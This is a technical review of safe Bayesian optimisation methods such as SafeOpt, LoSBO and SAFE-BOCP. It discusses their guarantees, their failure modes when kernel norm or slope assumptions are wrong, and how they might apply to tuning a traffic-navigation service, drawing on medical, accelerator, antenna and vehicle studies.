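*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents StageOpt, which first enlarges the safe set as far as it can and then runs an ordinary search within it. This avoids comparing uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about quality, which may have different units. In simulations with 100 trials per run, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good configurations sooner. The researchers also tested constrained expected improvement, the score that weighs improvement against the chance of meeting the limit. When they allowed it a risk of only 0.1% per trial, to make its safety comparable,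 it became so cautious that it missed the best configuration.

Researchers also tested StageOpt live on a patient with paralysis in all four limbs, in 564 trials over ten weeks of spinal stimulation intended to improve grip. The algorithm chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern. StageOpt sampled no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that the search had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 the results were clearly better than those of the physicians' best choice.

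This is the strongest evidence here that safe exploration can work when a bad trial would hurt someone, but it comes from a single patient. The method assumed that the patient's response to stimulation stayed the same for ten weeks, so any natural recovery or benefit from practice would have made the later patterns look better than they were. The number of trials would also be hard to match on a road, because 400 CrowdNav trials at 100 minutes each would take four weeks of continuous driving.

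For drivers, enlarging the safe set first has a drawback. The trials that enlarge it tend to lie near its edge, where complaint rates may be close to the limit, and many of the configurations they certify may be of no use. GoOSE avoids much of this by checking safety only where the optimiser wants to go. As Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, describe it, the method works as an add-on to any ordinary optimiser:

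1. The optimiser proposes a configuration from among those that might turn out to be safe.
2. If the configuration is already in the safe set, the system runs it.
3. If it isn't, GoOSE runs other configurations from the safe set, chosen to settle whether the proposed one is safe.
4. Once GoOSE has certified the proposal, the system runs it. If certification proves impossible, GoOSE removes the proposal from the list and the optimiser makes another.

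In the CrowdNav example, a proposed setting of 0.12 could run immediately. A proposed setting of 0.19 would first require trials at settings such as 0.15. It would not require trials near 0.05, because those would provide little information about 0.19.

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on 40 artificial functions of one setting and ten of two settings. It approached the best safe value faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially with two settings, where a safe set has a longer edge to explore. In a simulation of a Mars rover that had to avoid steep slopes, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% as many measurements as an undirected method, which explored in all directions. A rival method needed 38% as many, but its travel cost during exploration was 0.7% of the undirected method's, compared with 12.7% for GoOSE. Taking fewer measurements therefore doesn't guarantee a lower travel cost,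 just as running fewer trials would not guarantee fewer complaints.

Information-based safe exploration chooses trials by how much they are expected to reveal. SafeOpt tries the configuration with the widest bounds, on the assumption that this trial will reveal the most. That can fail when some configurations produce much noisier results than others. If a configuration sometimes causes a jam and sometimes doesn't, its bounds may stay wide after several trials, so SafeOpt keeps returning to it even though each trial reveals little. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) instead calculate how much a trial at a safe configuration $x$ should reveal about whether another configuration $z$ is safe, and choose the pair with the highest value. To find the best configuration, they add a similar score for how much a trial should reveal about the best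 achievable value. Their method needs no smoothness limit $L$ and no fixed list of configurations, and they report that it gains more information from each trial than earlier methods.

### Tuning a particle accelerator

SafeOpt has to keep bounds for every configuration, which becomes impractical with many settings. LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies SafeOpt along one line through the space of configurations at a time, so each search is one-dimensional however many settings the system has.

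Kirschner and colleagues used it at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland to raise the beam intensity of SwissFEL, an X-ray laser driven by a particle accelerator, by adjusting up to 40 settings. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints Using Bayesian Optimization* (2022), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues added a limit on the size of each step and tested the method on SwissFEL and on the institute's high-intensity proton accelerator. They tuned up to 16 settings under more than 200 constraints, including limits on signals that show where the machine is losing particles.

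These were real machines with more settings than CrowdNav's seven, so neither that number of settings nor a long list of constraints rules out safe exploration. A bigger difference is how quickly operators can detect and stop harm. An accelerator's instruments respond quickly to a new setting, and its operators can switch off the beam if losses rise. A city can't stop its traffic that way, and it gets complaints only after people have driven home.

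### Good configurations beyond an unsafe gap

Every method that spreads out from a known safe point can miss a better region that lies beyond a bad one. Suppose the complaint rate is 4% at a route randomisation of 0.10, rises steadily to 7% at 0.20 and falls back to 4% at 0.30, where trips are fastest. Settings from 0.17 to 0.23 then break a 6% limit. SafeOpt will not expand past them, so it never tries 0.30.

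Sui and colleagues built this limitation into their definition of success. If the algorithm can measure complaint rates to within $\varepsilon$, one round of expansion from a set $S$ reaches

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\big\{x\in D:\ c(x')+\varepsilon+L\,d(x',x)\le\ell\ \text{ for some } x'\in S\big\}.$$

Repeating this step until it adds no new configurations gives the largest region that the search could certify as safe. The search is guaranteed to find the best configuration only within that region.

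The search can stop even before it reaches a setting that breaks the limit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3 percentage points and the same smoothness limit as before, it would stop at 0.15 in this example. The true rate there is 5.5%, the measurement error raises it to 5.8%, and the next step could add 0.3 points. The setting 0.16 has a rate of 5.8% and is acceptable, but SafeOpt can't certify it as safe.

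With seven settings to adjust, the search may be able to go around combinations predicted to be unsafe. For example, high randomisation might cause complaints only when many cars also act as explorers. The search could then lower the share of explorers, raise randomisation and raise the share again. Each detour takes more trials, and the operator can't tell beforehand whether one exists.

GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues developed for robots and demonstrated on a robot arm, can cross gaps between safe regions because it can interrupt a bad trial. It first explores locally, much as SafeOpt does, and learns the positions and speeds from which a known safe controller can take over. It then tries a distant, uncertified controller and monitors the robot's movement throughout. If the robot approaches a state from which the safe controller might not recover, GoSafeOpt switches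 to that controller. If the trial ends without a switch, the new controller becomes another starting point for local exploration.

### Why a jam outlasts the settings that caused it

When a robot starts to go wrong, its safe controller can act on it directly. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' experiments, the system measured the drone's state 70 times a second, so a safe controller could in principle react within a fraction of a second. A navigation service can restore its baseline settings just as quickly, but that doesn't remove the cars already in a queue.

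Suppose a street lets 20 cars through a minute. A trial configuration sends it 25 a minute for half an hour, which leaves a queue of 150. The service then returns to the baseline and sends only 15 a minute, so the queue shrinks by five cars a minute and takes another half-hour to clear. Drivers spend a total of 4,500 car-minutes in the queue, half of them after the service has returned to the baseline. The real delay could be worse, because a long queue may block the junction behind it and hold up drivers who were going somewhere else.

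If the service restores the baseline earlier, when the queue reaches 50 cars, the jam lasts 20 minutes in total and causes 500 car-minutes of delay, a ninth as much as with the later switch. So a version of GoSafeOpt for traffic would have to monitor queues rather than complaints, and its trigger would have to allow for the time the road needs to recover. It would also need evidence that the baseline can clear a queue of a given length, because a configuration that works well on free-flowing roads may not be able to clear a jam.

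GoOSE has a related rule for systems in which one decision affects the next. It excludes any state from which no safe path leads back, even if the state itself meets the limit. For a rover, this could be a ledge with only steep slopes leading off it. For a road network, it could be a queue one car short of blocking a junction. The rule requires a reliable map of which states lead to which. This is harder to produce for traffic, which depends on thousands of drivers, than for the simulated rover, which moved predictably from one square to the next.

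SafeOpt's proof assumes that trials leave the system unchanged, so it doesn't require a reset between them. On real roads, if a trial ends with 150 cars in a queue, the next configuration starts with that queue and may look unsafe because of it. The operator should let the roads clear under the baseline before the next trial, although this makes the search longer.

### Where the first safe configurations come from

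The guarantee depends on the starting set being safe, because SafeOpt accepts every starting configuration without checking it. For a navigation service, the obvious choice is the baseline, since thousands of drivers have already used it and the operator can measure its complaint rate before the search. Berkenkamp and colleagues also suggest simulation and expert knowledge as sources, but a simulated result is weaker evidence than a measured one.

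A search that starts from only one setting known to be safe can be slow at first, and it can't reach safe settings separated from that one by unsafe ones. A company that runs the same system in several places could use results from one place to help the search in another. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), two researchers at the telecoms company Ericsson, tried this with mobile-phone antennas in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*. An antenna's tilt affects connection speeds and how many users have an adequate signal. Testing a new tilt can take a day, and a bad one can cut people off.

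Their method, CoSBO, has to choose the most similar other site before it has any results for tilt at the new one, so it compares the sites on a different setting, the width of the antenna's beam, which it has already modelled at each site. It takes ten data points on tilt from the site with the highest correlation and adds them to the new site's model with less weight than local measurements. It then runs SafeOpt-MC.

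The researchers simulated 15 networks, made from five city maps with three levels of phone traffic each, and started from ten different safe points in each network. With data from the most similar site, CoSBO found the best tilt about seven trials sooner than SafeOpt-MC alone, which would save a week at one trial a day. The two methods' results overlapped much more for beam width. When the researchers deliberately used data from the least similar site, CoSBO still did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

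Borrowed data can also let the algorithm explore regions that local exploration would never reach. In one of the paper's examples, the transferred points created three separate regions that the algorithm treated as safe, and it explored all of them. This helps if the regions really are safe at the new site. But the comparison measured how quickly each method found a good value, not how often borrowed data might make an unsafe setting look safe. The simulations also gave the algorithms the true minimum and maximum of each function for scaling, which an operator of a live network would have to estimate.

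None of these studies tested safe exploration on a public road. The nearest equivalent of the antenna method would be for a navigation company to borrow CrowdNav results from a similar town. It might compare the towns on how trip times respond to the data freshness threshold, then transfer what it has learned about route randomisation. But even if two towns respond alike to fresher data, a route randomisation value of 0.25 could be harmless in one with wide parallel streets and cause jams in one with a single bridge. The company could use the borrowed results to choose which direction to explore first, and still require local trials before adding a configuration to the safe set.

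## When the safety guarantee does not hold

SafeOpt guarantees that every trial in the search will probably meet the limit, provided the operator's assumptions about the complaint rate are true. The guarantee allows for unlucky measurements but not for a wrong assumption, and the operator has to make the assumptions before trying most of the configurations they apply to.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nobody can certify a course of action as safe without assuming some structure in the unknown system. For example, a complaint rate of 4% at a route randomisation of 0.10 gives no information about the complaint rate at 0.11 without an assumption about how the rate varies with the setting.

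### When the slope limit is too low

SafeOpt makes that connection through its slope limit. In the earlier CrowdNav example, it certified a move of 0.05 from a setting where the complaint rate was at most 4.5%. Under the assumed slope limit of 0.30 per unit, the move could add at most 1.5 percentage points, bringing the complaint rate to no more than the 6% allowed.

If the rate can change by 0.60 per unit, the same move can add 3 points and lead to 7.5%, which is 375 complaints over 5,000 trips instead of the permitted 300. This can happen even if the measurement at 0.10 was perfectly accurate. Running more trips there would not help, because SafeOpt would use the extra precision to certify settings even further away.

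This mistake is easy to make with traffic. If a street can take 20 cars a minute, a queue grows when 21 arrive each minute but not when 19 do. The complaint rate may therefore change slowly over most of the range and steeply at one point, and the slope limit has to hold at that point too.

### The kernel, the norm and the noise

SafeOpt also relies on the Gaussian process's kernel. Each kernel defines a family of curves, and the true complaint rate has to belong to that family. A typical member is a weighted sum of bumps, each with the kernel's shape and centred on some configuration $x_i$:

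$$c(x)=\sum_i a_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad \|c\|^2=\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $c(x)$ is the complaint rate minus the rate expected before any trial. The family is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, and $\|c\|$ is the curve's RKHS norm. The norm measures the curve's complexity and is large when the curve is tall or changes quickly.

Suppose the complaint rate is one point above the prior guess at one setting and one point below it at another. With the kernel $e^{-100(x-x')^2}$, the deviation from the prior guess has a norm of at least 1.8 if the settings are 0.10 apart, 3.0 if 0.05 apart, and 7.1 if 0.02 apart.

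The operator must give SafeOpt an upper bound $B$ on the norm. A traffic engineer might reasonably guess how much complaints would rise if randomisation went up by 0.05, but has no obvious way to tell whether the norm is 3 or 30. It is still common to assume that the norm is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for example, makes this assumption even though it aims to cover several kinds of measurement noise.

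The guarantee requires noise that averages zero and is rarely very large. A calculation that treats trips as independent underestimates the noise in complaint rates, because one jam delays many drivers.

### Guesses in place of valid bounds

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens when these assumptions fail. To their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretically valid bounds with a guess, such as two, three or four standard deviations. A search that relies on such a guess has no proof of safety, even if it goes well.

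The original formula gave at least 254 standard deviations in the earlier CrowdNav calculation, which is too wide to use. Fiedler and colleagues instead used a later result, under which the number is

$$B+\frac{R}{\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\det(I+K/\lambda^2)}{\delta}\right)} .$$

$R$ limits the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise level in the model, $K$ is the table of kernel values between past trials and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. If $R=\lambda$, the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation give at most $B+3.2$ standard deviations. The formula is usable, but only if $B$ is valid. If the norm is 10, the bounds must extend more than ten standard deviations either side, compared with the common choice of two.

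The researchers first tested the common choice, bounds of two standard deviations, without running a search. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, and 10,000 noisy datasets from each. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the bounds worked far better for some functions than for others. The data came from only part of the range, but the check covered all of it, so some failures may have been far from any data, where SafeOpt would not yet run a trial.

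The researchers then ran SafeOpt itself, with a correct slope limit. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 searches broke the safety limit at least once. With the valid formula and the correct norm, none did. When they entered a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 searches broke the limit, although the formula was set to allow only a 1% chance of failure.

The next table summarises searches on all 100 functions. Final performance is the distance from the safety limit to the value the search found, divided by the distance from the safety limit to the best possible value.

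| Width of the bounds | Searches with a violation, average | Same, worst function | Searches that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Formula, norm too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Formula, correct norm (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Formula, norm too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 76.7% |

The 2,862 violations came from the worst of the 100 functions, and the average was much lower. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately. With the norm set too low, the average of 0.86% is within the 1% target, while the worst function exceeds that target thirteenfold. A city has only one road network, and its operator can't tell in advance whether it resembles the average function or the worst one.

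Entering a very high norm to be safe doesn't solve the problem, because the bounds become so wide that the search often can't leave its starting point. In the table, doubling the correct norm more than doubled the share of searches that never got started.

An unsuitable kernel can also cause violations. The kernel's length scale sets how far apart two configurations can be before their results lose most of their correlation. When the researchers set it four times too long, the model treated the function as much smoother than it was, and 12.57% of searches broke the limit. The paper also reports 943 violations in 10,000 searches (9.43%) on the worst function. The two figures can't both be right, because the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

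The operator can't find the right width by trial and error either, because each error would be a violation. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, in practice, these algorithms search cautiously but do not guarantee safety. In the spinal stimulation trial, the algorithm sampled no unsafe pattern. That result stands, but the proof is no reason to expect the same result in another patient.

### Can an operator estimate the norm?

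Measurements alone give only a lower limit on the norm, because the curve may have a sharp peak between the measured points. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) describes a way to extrapolate from that limit. The method fits the simplest curve through a set of measured points, calculates its norm and repeats this with more points each time. The norms rise and should level off, and the method estimates the value at which they do.

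The method needs safe, noise-free access to the function, which no operator has on a real road. A simulator would be safe, but CrowdNav's results are noisy and the estimate would describe the simulator rather than the road. It also excludes the bell-shaped kernel in the example above. The method is still useful as a warning, because if the norms keep growing instead of levelling off, the function does not belong to the kernel's family.

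### Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is to remove the norm from the safety calculation. Mathematicians call a function with a limited slope Lipschitz continuous, so the researchers named their method Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO. With the signs reversed to suit a complaint rate that must stay below a limit $\ell$, it works as follows:

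1. The operator supplies a safe starting configuration, a slope limit $L$ and a noise bound $E$, the largest possible gap between a measured complaint rate and the true one.
2. After a trial at $x_{t-1}$ with a measured rate of $y_{t-1}$, the algorithm adds to the safe set every configuration $x$ for which
$$y_{t-1}+E+L\,d(x_{t-1},x)\le\ell .$$
3. The algorithm uses a Gaussian process to choose its next trial from the safe set, as SafeOpt does, and returns to step 2.

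The true rate at $x_{t-1}$ is at most $y_{t-1}+E$, and moving to $x$ adds at most $L\,d(x_{t-1},x)$, so no trial can break the limit if both assumptions are true. The guarantee then has no failure probability. The Gaussian process now affects only how quickly the search finds a good configuration, so the operator can adjust its kernel or narrow its bounds during the search without putting drivers at risk.

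In tests on 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, almost always got started and reached a final performance of 90.9%, compared with 82.5% for SafeOpt with the correct norm. The lack of violations was guaranteed because the researchers calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%. The experiment is evidence that LoSBO searches well, but it could not test whether an operator would choose a valid limit. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will find a nearly optimal configuration. The researchers suspect that it explores badly in some cases, although they did not observe any.

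*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) also assumes a known slope limit rather than an explicit norm bound, partly because slopes can be more intuitive to estimate from data. But estimating the slope on the live system requires trials that are already safe. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a summary for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the limit from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, and leave engineers to judge each case.

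The noise in a complaint count has no useful absolute bound, so on CrowdNav LoSBO's guarantee again holds only with high probability. Suppose a trial measures a complaint rate of 4.0% at a route randomisation of 0.10, and the operator sets the noise bound $E$ at 0.5 points. With a slope limit of 0.30, LoSBO certifies settings up to 0.05 away. But even with 5,000 independent trips, the measured rate would be more than 0.5 points too low in about one trial in 28. Setting $E$ at 1.1 points, or four standard errors, makes such an error very unlikely but reduces the certified distance to 0.03.

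Like SafeOpt, LoSBO needs a list of configurations to check, which becomes impractical beyond about three settings. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the list by searching within a ball around each past trial, whose radius is the distance the slope limit allows. The researchers tested it on functions of up to ten settings. To use it on CrowdNav, the operator would first have to put the seven settings on a common scale. A single slope limit would then have to cover the most sensitive setting, which would make the search unnecessarily slow in the others.

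### Tuning a self-driving car

Engineers at the car-parts company ZF and researchers at RWTH Aachen University tested the approach on a real vehicle. Their paper, *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025), extends LoSBO to several constraints, each with its own slope limit and noise bound. A configuration enters the safe set only if it passes the safety check for every constraint.

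The researchers tuned up to three settings of the software that steers a self-driving Opel Astra along a planned path. Each trial was one lap of a closed track with two straights and two turns, at about 55 km/h on the straights. The objective combined the average errors in position and direction with the largest distance from the path.

The car had two safety limits. It could stray no more than 2 metres from its path, and after a simulated sideways displacement of 1 metre on a straight, it could turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second. The second limit was necessary because a configuration could follow the turns closely but still swing from side to side on the straight.

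The researchers scaled each setting to run from 0 to 1. For the first vehicle test, they assumed that the largest distance from the path would change by at most 4 metres per unit, or 0.4 metres for a tenth of the range. They estimated this limit from expert knowledge and simulations.

In the first vehicle test, tuning one setting over 15 trials improved performance by 70% compared with a deliberately cautious starting value. The second test started from a safe configuration based on the first, and tuning all three settings over 13 trials improved performance by a further 28%. Neither test broke a limit.

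These results show that the method can improve a real controller in very few trials. They are weaker evidence of safety, because 28 independent trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 10%. In 100 simulated runs of each version, neither the new method nor SafeOpt-MC broke a limit, so the comparison shows no safety advantage.

Communication faults gave the optimiser some false measurements during the vehicle tests. A false measurement can exceed the noise bound, in which case the safety proof no longer applies, although Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to such errors. If a faulty sensor reported 0.5 metres when the true distance was 1.8, the algorithm could certify settings that would take the car off its path.

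Engineers can also use a car's physics to judge how much a small change in a steering setting should affect the car. It is harder to judge how much a small change in a traffic setting should affect a city's complaint rate, because the effect depends on thousands of drivers and on how close each street is to capacity.

### Controlling the fraction of unsafe trials

Some operators could accept a few violations if they could control the number. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces SAFE-BOCP for this purpose. The method uses online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's uncertainty by tracking how often its past predictions failed. This allows it to limit the fraction of unsafe trials without assuming anything about the kernel, norm or slope of the constrained quantity.

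The operator chooses the number of trials $T$ and the largest acceptable fraction of violations $\alpha$. The algorithm keeps a caution score $s_t$, which starts below 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Convert the score into the width of the safety bounds. A score of 0 or less gives no margin, 0.95 gives about two standard deviations, and 1 or more gives infinitely wide bounds.
2. Run a configuration that meets the limit according to those bounds. If they are infinitely wide, only the known safe starting configurations qualify.
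3. Set $e_t=1$ if the trial broke the limit and $e_t=0$ otherwise.
4. Update the score:
$$s_{t+1}=s_t+\eta\,(e_t-a),\qquad a=\frac{1}{T-1}\left(T\alpha-1-\frac{1-s_1}{\eta}\right).$$

The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the algorithm reacts. Each safe trial lowers the score a little, and each violation raises it sharply.

Suppose a CrowdNav search has 20 trials and may break the 6% complaint limit in at most four of them (20%). With $\eta=2$ and $s_1=0.95$, $a$ is about 0.157. After two safe trials, the score has fallen to 0.32 and the bounds have narrowed from 1.96 to 0.42 standard deviations. If the third trial breaks the limit, the score rises to 2.01. Drivers then get a known safe configuration for the next four trials, until the score is below 1 again.

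The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because the algorithm can always stop violations by returning to a safe configuration. But the algorithm reacts only after a violation, so the first one can still happen. The paper states its theorem for any target above zero, yet with a 1% target and 20 trials, a single early violation breaks the guarantee because it makes the violation rate 5%.

Noisy measurements require an extra margin. For the safety guarantee to hold with 90% probability over 20 trials, the algorithm would have to count any CrowdNav trial with a measured complaint rate above about 5.1% as a violation. The baseline's measured rate would have to stay reliably below that level, or even baseline trials would raise the caution score.

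This version also assumes that the noise is independent between trials and that the operator can bound the chance of a large error. Zhang and colleagues propose estimating that chance from noise samples. With their formula, the CrowdNav example would need more than 54,000 samples for 95% confidence in the estimate. If each sample took a live baseline trial of 100 minutes, collecting them would take about ten years. Even a simulator that needs six minutes per trial would take about 225 days, so an operator would probably rely on a statistical model of the noise instead.

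In simulations with an unsuitable kernel and noise-free safety measurements, Zhang and colleagues allowed SAFE-BOCP up to 30% unsafe trials. It stayed within that target throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by trial 20. SafeOpt is designed to have no violations, but its violation rate was above 30% for much of the early search. When the kernel and norm were correct, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value in 20 trials. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with a 10% allowance, so allowing unsafe trials made little difference in that case.

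The researchers also repeated the film-recommendation test with a stricter threshold that counted any rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe. They couldn't calculate the norm for real ratings, so they guessed 3 for SafeOpt. In 100 recommendations to each of ten users, SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the fraction of unsafe films within each target they tried. In a simulated chemical reaction, SafeOpt met its safety target only when measurements were very noisy, because more noise widened its bounds.

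### Minor delays and serious injuries

Each method also needs a safe starting configuration. Beyond that, their promises and conditions are:

| Method | Promise about the whole search | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | Probably no violations | Suitable kernel, valid norm bound and slope limit, well-behaved noise |
| LoSBO | No violations | Valid slope limit and noise bound |
| SAFE-BOCP | At most a chosen fraction of trials break the limit | Noise-free measurements, or independent noise with a known bound on large errors |

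Controlling the fraction of violations is reasonable when the harm is a minor delay. Drivers can recover from losing two minutes, and the operator is unlikely to be able to verify a norm for city traffic. However, like other methods that count violations, SAFE-BOCP ignores their severity. Four trials with a complaint rate of 7% would produce 200 more complaints than the 6% limit allows, while four at 40% would produce 6,800 more. An operator should therefore combine SAFE-BOCP with early stopping and a limit on total harm.

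A guarantee that 80% of trials will be safe is unacceptable when an unsafe trial could cause serious injury. Zhang and colleagues introduce their problem with a company testing new drugs on patients, where allowing a fraction of trials to be unsafe might be acceptable for mild side effects but not for organ damage. SafeOpt and LoSBO rightly aim for no violations, but engineers should trust them only when there is good evidence for their assumptions and each trial measures the danger directly. The car trials meet the second condition because they measure the car's distance from its path. CrowdNav's trials do not measure crash risk directly, so the operator has to rely on fixed safety rules to control it.

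### Checks before relying on a guarantee

An operator should find out how the software's parameters were chosen. If the bounds are two standard deviations wide because that is the default, the published proof does not apply. If the software re-estimates its kernel during the search, the safe set may change for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Menn and colleagues, this led to violations in two earlier applications of SafeOpt-MC.

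The assumed noise level is the easiest assumption to test, because the operator can repeat the baseline without exposing drivers to anything new. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* recommends repeating the initial configuration before the search to find a realistic noise level. With a 4% complaint rate and 5,000 independent trips per trial, the measured rate should have a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points across trials. If ten baseline trials in similar traffic give a standard deviation of 0.6 points, trips are probably affecting one another, and margins that assume independent trips are too small.

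The operator can look for steep slopes in a simulator, especially where streets are close to capacity, and then check each live result against the slope limit. Suppose the complaint rate is 3.0% at one setting and 4.6% at another 0.02 away. Under a slope limit of 0.30, the rates should differ by at most 0.6 points. They differ by 1.6, and the extra 1.0 point is about 2.6 standard errors. Both rates are within the 6% complaint limit, so the operator has a chance to stop and raise the slope limit before drivers experience a violation. Passing this check doesn't prove that the slope limit holds elsewhere.

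Before each trial, the software should record its predicted range of complaint rates. If results fall outside these ranges much more often than they should, the model is overconfident, and the operator should return to the baseline.

The operator should also run the complete search many times in a simulator, with deliberate errors in the slope limit, length scale and noise. The operator should judge the search by its results in the worst traffic situation, because Fiedler and colleagues' averages hid very high violation rates for some functions. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of searches break the safety limit requires 299 independent searches with no violations. At 20 trials per search and six minutes of computing per trial, one machine would need about 25 days for each traffic situation.

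## Changing traffic and drivers outside the trial

An operator has to test a search separately in each traffic situation, because a configuration that is safe with 500 cars can be harmful with 750. Suppose that with 500 cars a configuration sends 15 cars a minute down a street that can take 20. With 750 cars and the same settings and mix of routes, 22.5 cars arrive each minute, so a queue grows by 2.5 cars a minute and reaches 75 after half an hour.

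The settings that matter most also change with traffic. In the 2018 CrowdNav experiments, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues found that re-routing frequency had the second most significant effect when 750 cars used the service, but was outside the top three in both situations with 350 cars. A model fitted in light traffic may therefore lead a search to focus on the wrong settings in heavy traffic.

### Sorting traffic into three situations

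Fredericks and colleagues looked for good configurations separately for each situation. In their 2019 study, every car used the configurable router, so they defined a situation only by a range for the number of cars.

They began by working out which numbers belonged together. They ran CrowdNav with 14 different numbers of cars, from 150 to 800, and collected 5,000 trip overheads at each. They summarised each set with six statistics, including the mean, the median and the 90th percentile. An algorithm called k-means then sorted the 14 summaries into clusters. To decide how many clusters to use, the researchers tried two to nine and scored each result with the average Silhouette coefficient,

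$$sc=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is a summary's average distance from the others in its own cluster and $b$ is its average distance from those in the next nearest one. A score near 1 means that the summary fits its cluster well. Three clusters scored highest: low traffic (up to 500 cars), medium traffic (501 to 700) and high traffic (701 to 800).

The researchers then compared search methods at 500, 700 and 800 cars, with 100 trials per run and 30 runs of each method. The goals were to lower both trip overhead and routing cost, the time the router takes to re-route all the cars. They tested Bayesian optimisation, random search as a baseline, and two evolutionary methods, which repeatedly combine and alter a population of ten configurations. NSGA-II keeps the configurations that offer the best trade-offs between the two goals. Novelty search also rewards a configuration for being unlike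 earlier ones. The table gives the lowest trip overhead each method found, averaged over its 30 runs.

| Search | 500 cars | 700 cars | 800 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 1.630 | 1.821 | 1.920 |
| NSGA-II | 1.625 | 1.810 | 1.910 |
| Novelty search | 1.624 | 1.811 | 1.907 |
| Random search | 1.624 | 1.809 | 1.905 |

The small but statistically significant gap between Bayesian optimisation and random search with 500 cars also appeared with 700 and 800. NSGA-II had the best average routing cost with 500 cars, and Bayesian optimisation had the best with 700 and 800, but none of the differences with 800 cars was significant. On both goals together, Bayesian optimisation was slightly ahead over the first ten trials with 700 and 800 cars. This early lead matters on a real road because few operators could run 100 trials there.

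Traffic affected the overhead much more than the choice of method did. Going from 500 to 700 cars added more than 0.18 with every method, while the methods differed by at most 0.015. If an operator had limited the overhead to 1.70, every method would on average have found a configuration that met the limit with 500 cars, but none would have with 700. A fixed limit that is easy to meet at noon can therefore be impossible to meet at rush hour. An operator can avoid this by limiting how far the overhead may exceed the baseline in the same traffic.

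The clusters are less useful for protecting drivers. They group car counts by how long trips took, not by how trips respond to a change in settings, so a configuration that works with 300 cars could still cause jams with 500. The method also assumes that a search finishes before the situation changes. At 100 minutes per trial, 100 trials would take about a week. Fredericks and colleagues leave to future work the idea of pausing a search and resuming it when the same traffic returns. An operator who does this should keep a separate list of rejected configurations for each situation because, as Fiez and colleagues note, an option that does badly today may be the best one later.

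### Adding the situation to the model's inputs

A model can also treat the number of cars as an extra input, which avoids sharp boundaries between situations. On CrowdNav this would work as follows:

1. Record the number of cars $s$ with the result of each trial.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to configurations and car numbers together, with a kernel such as
$$k\big((x,s),(x',s')\big)=k_x(x,x')\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-s')^2}{2\cdot100^2}\right).$$
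3. Before the next trial, count the cars on the road and calculate each configuration's bounds for that number.
4. Choose a configuration whose bounds meet the limit in the current traffic.

The optimiser chooses $x$ but cannot control the city's $s$. With this kernel, results for the same configuration at 500 and 600 cars have a correlation of 0.61, and a precise trial at 500 reduces the model's uncertainty at 600 by about 20%. Between 500 and 750 cars, the correlation is 0.04, and the same trial reduces the uncertainty at 750 by only 0.1%. The bounds at 750 remain almost as wide as if nobody had tried the configuration, so a cautious search would not rely on the earlier result to run it in heavy traffic.

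The operator therefore needs a safe starting configuration for each situation. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) add in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* that such a method can guarantee a near-optimal result only if each situation recurs often. Extra inputs help only with conditions that somebody measures. If the model includes the number of cars but not the weather, it will mix results from wet and dry roads.

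### TVSafeOpt and evidence that gets old

Conditions can also change gradually in ways that no input measures, such as shifts in where people work. Li and colleagues designed TVSafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt for problems that change over time. It gives older trials less weight and can remove a configuration from the safe set. Each cycle has four steps, given here with the signs reversed for a complaint limit $\ell$.

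1. Fit a Gaussian process whose kernel includes time, so that the correlation between two trials shrinks as the gap between them grows.
2. Widen each configuration's previous bounds by $L(t-1)$, the most the complaint rate could have changed since the last time step, and keep the part that overlaps the model's new bounds.
3. Rebuild the safe set from the previous one. A configuration $x'$ qualifies if some member $x$ of the previous set satisfies
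$$\overline{c}_t(x)+L_x\,d(x,x')+L(t)\le\ell,$$
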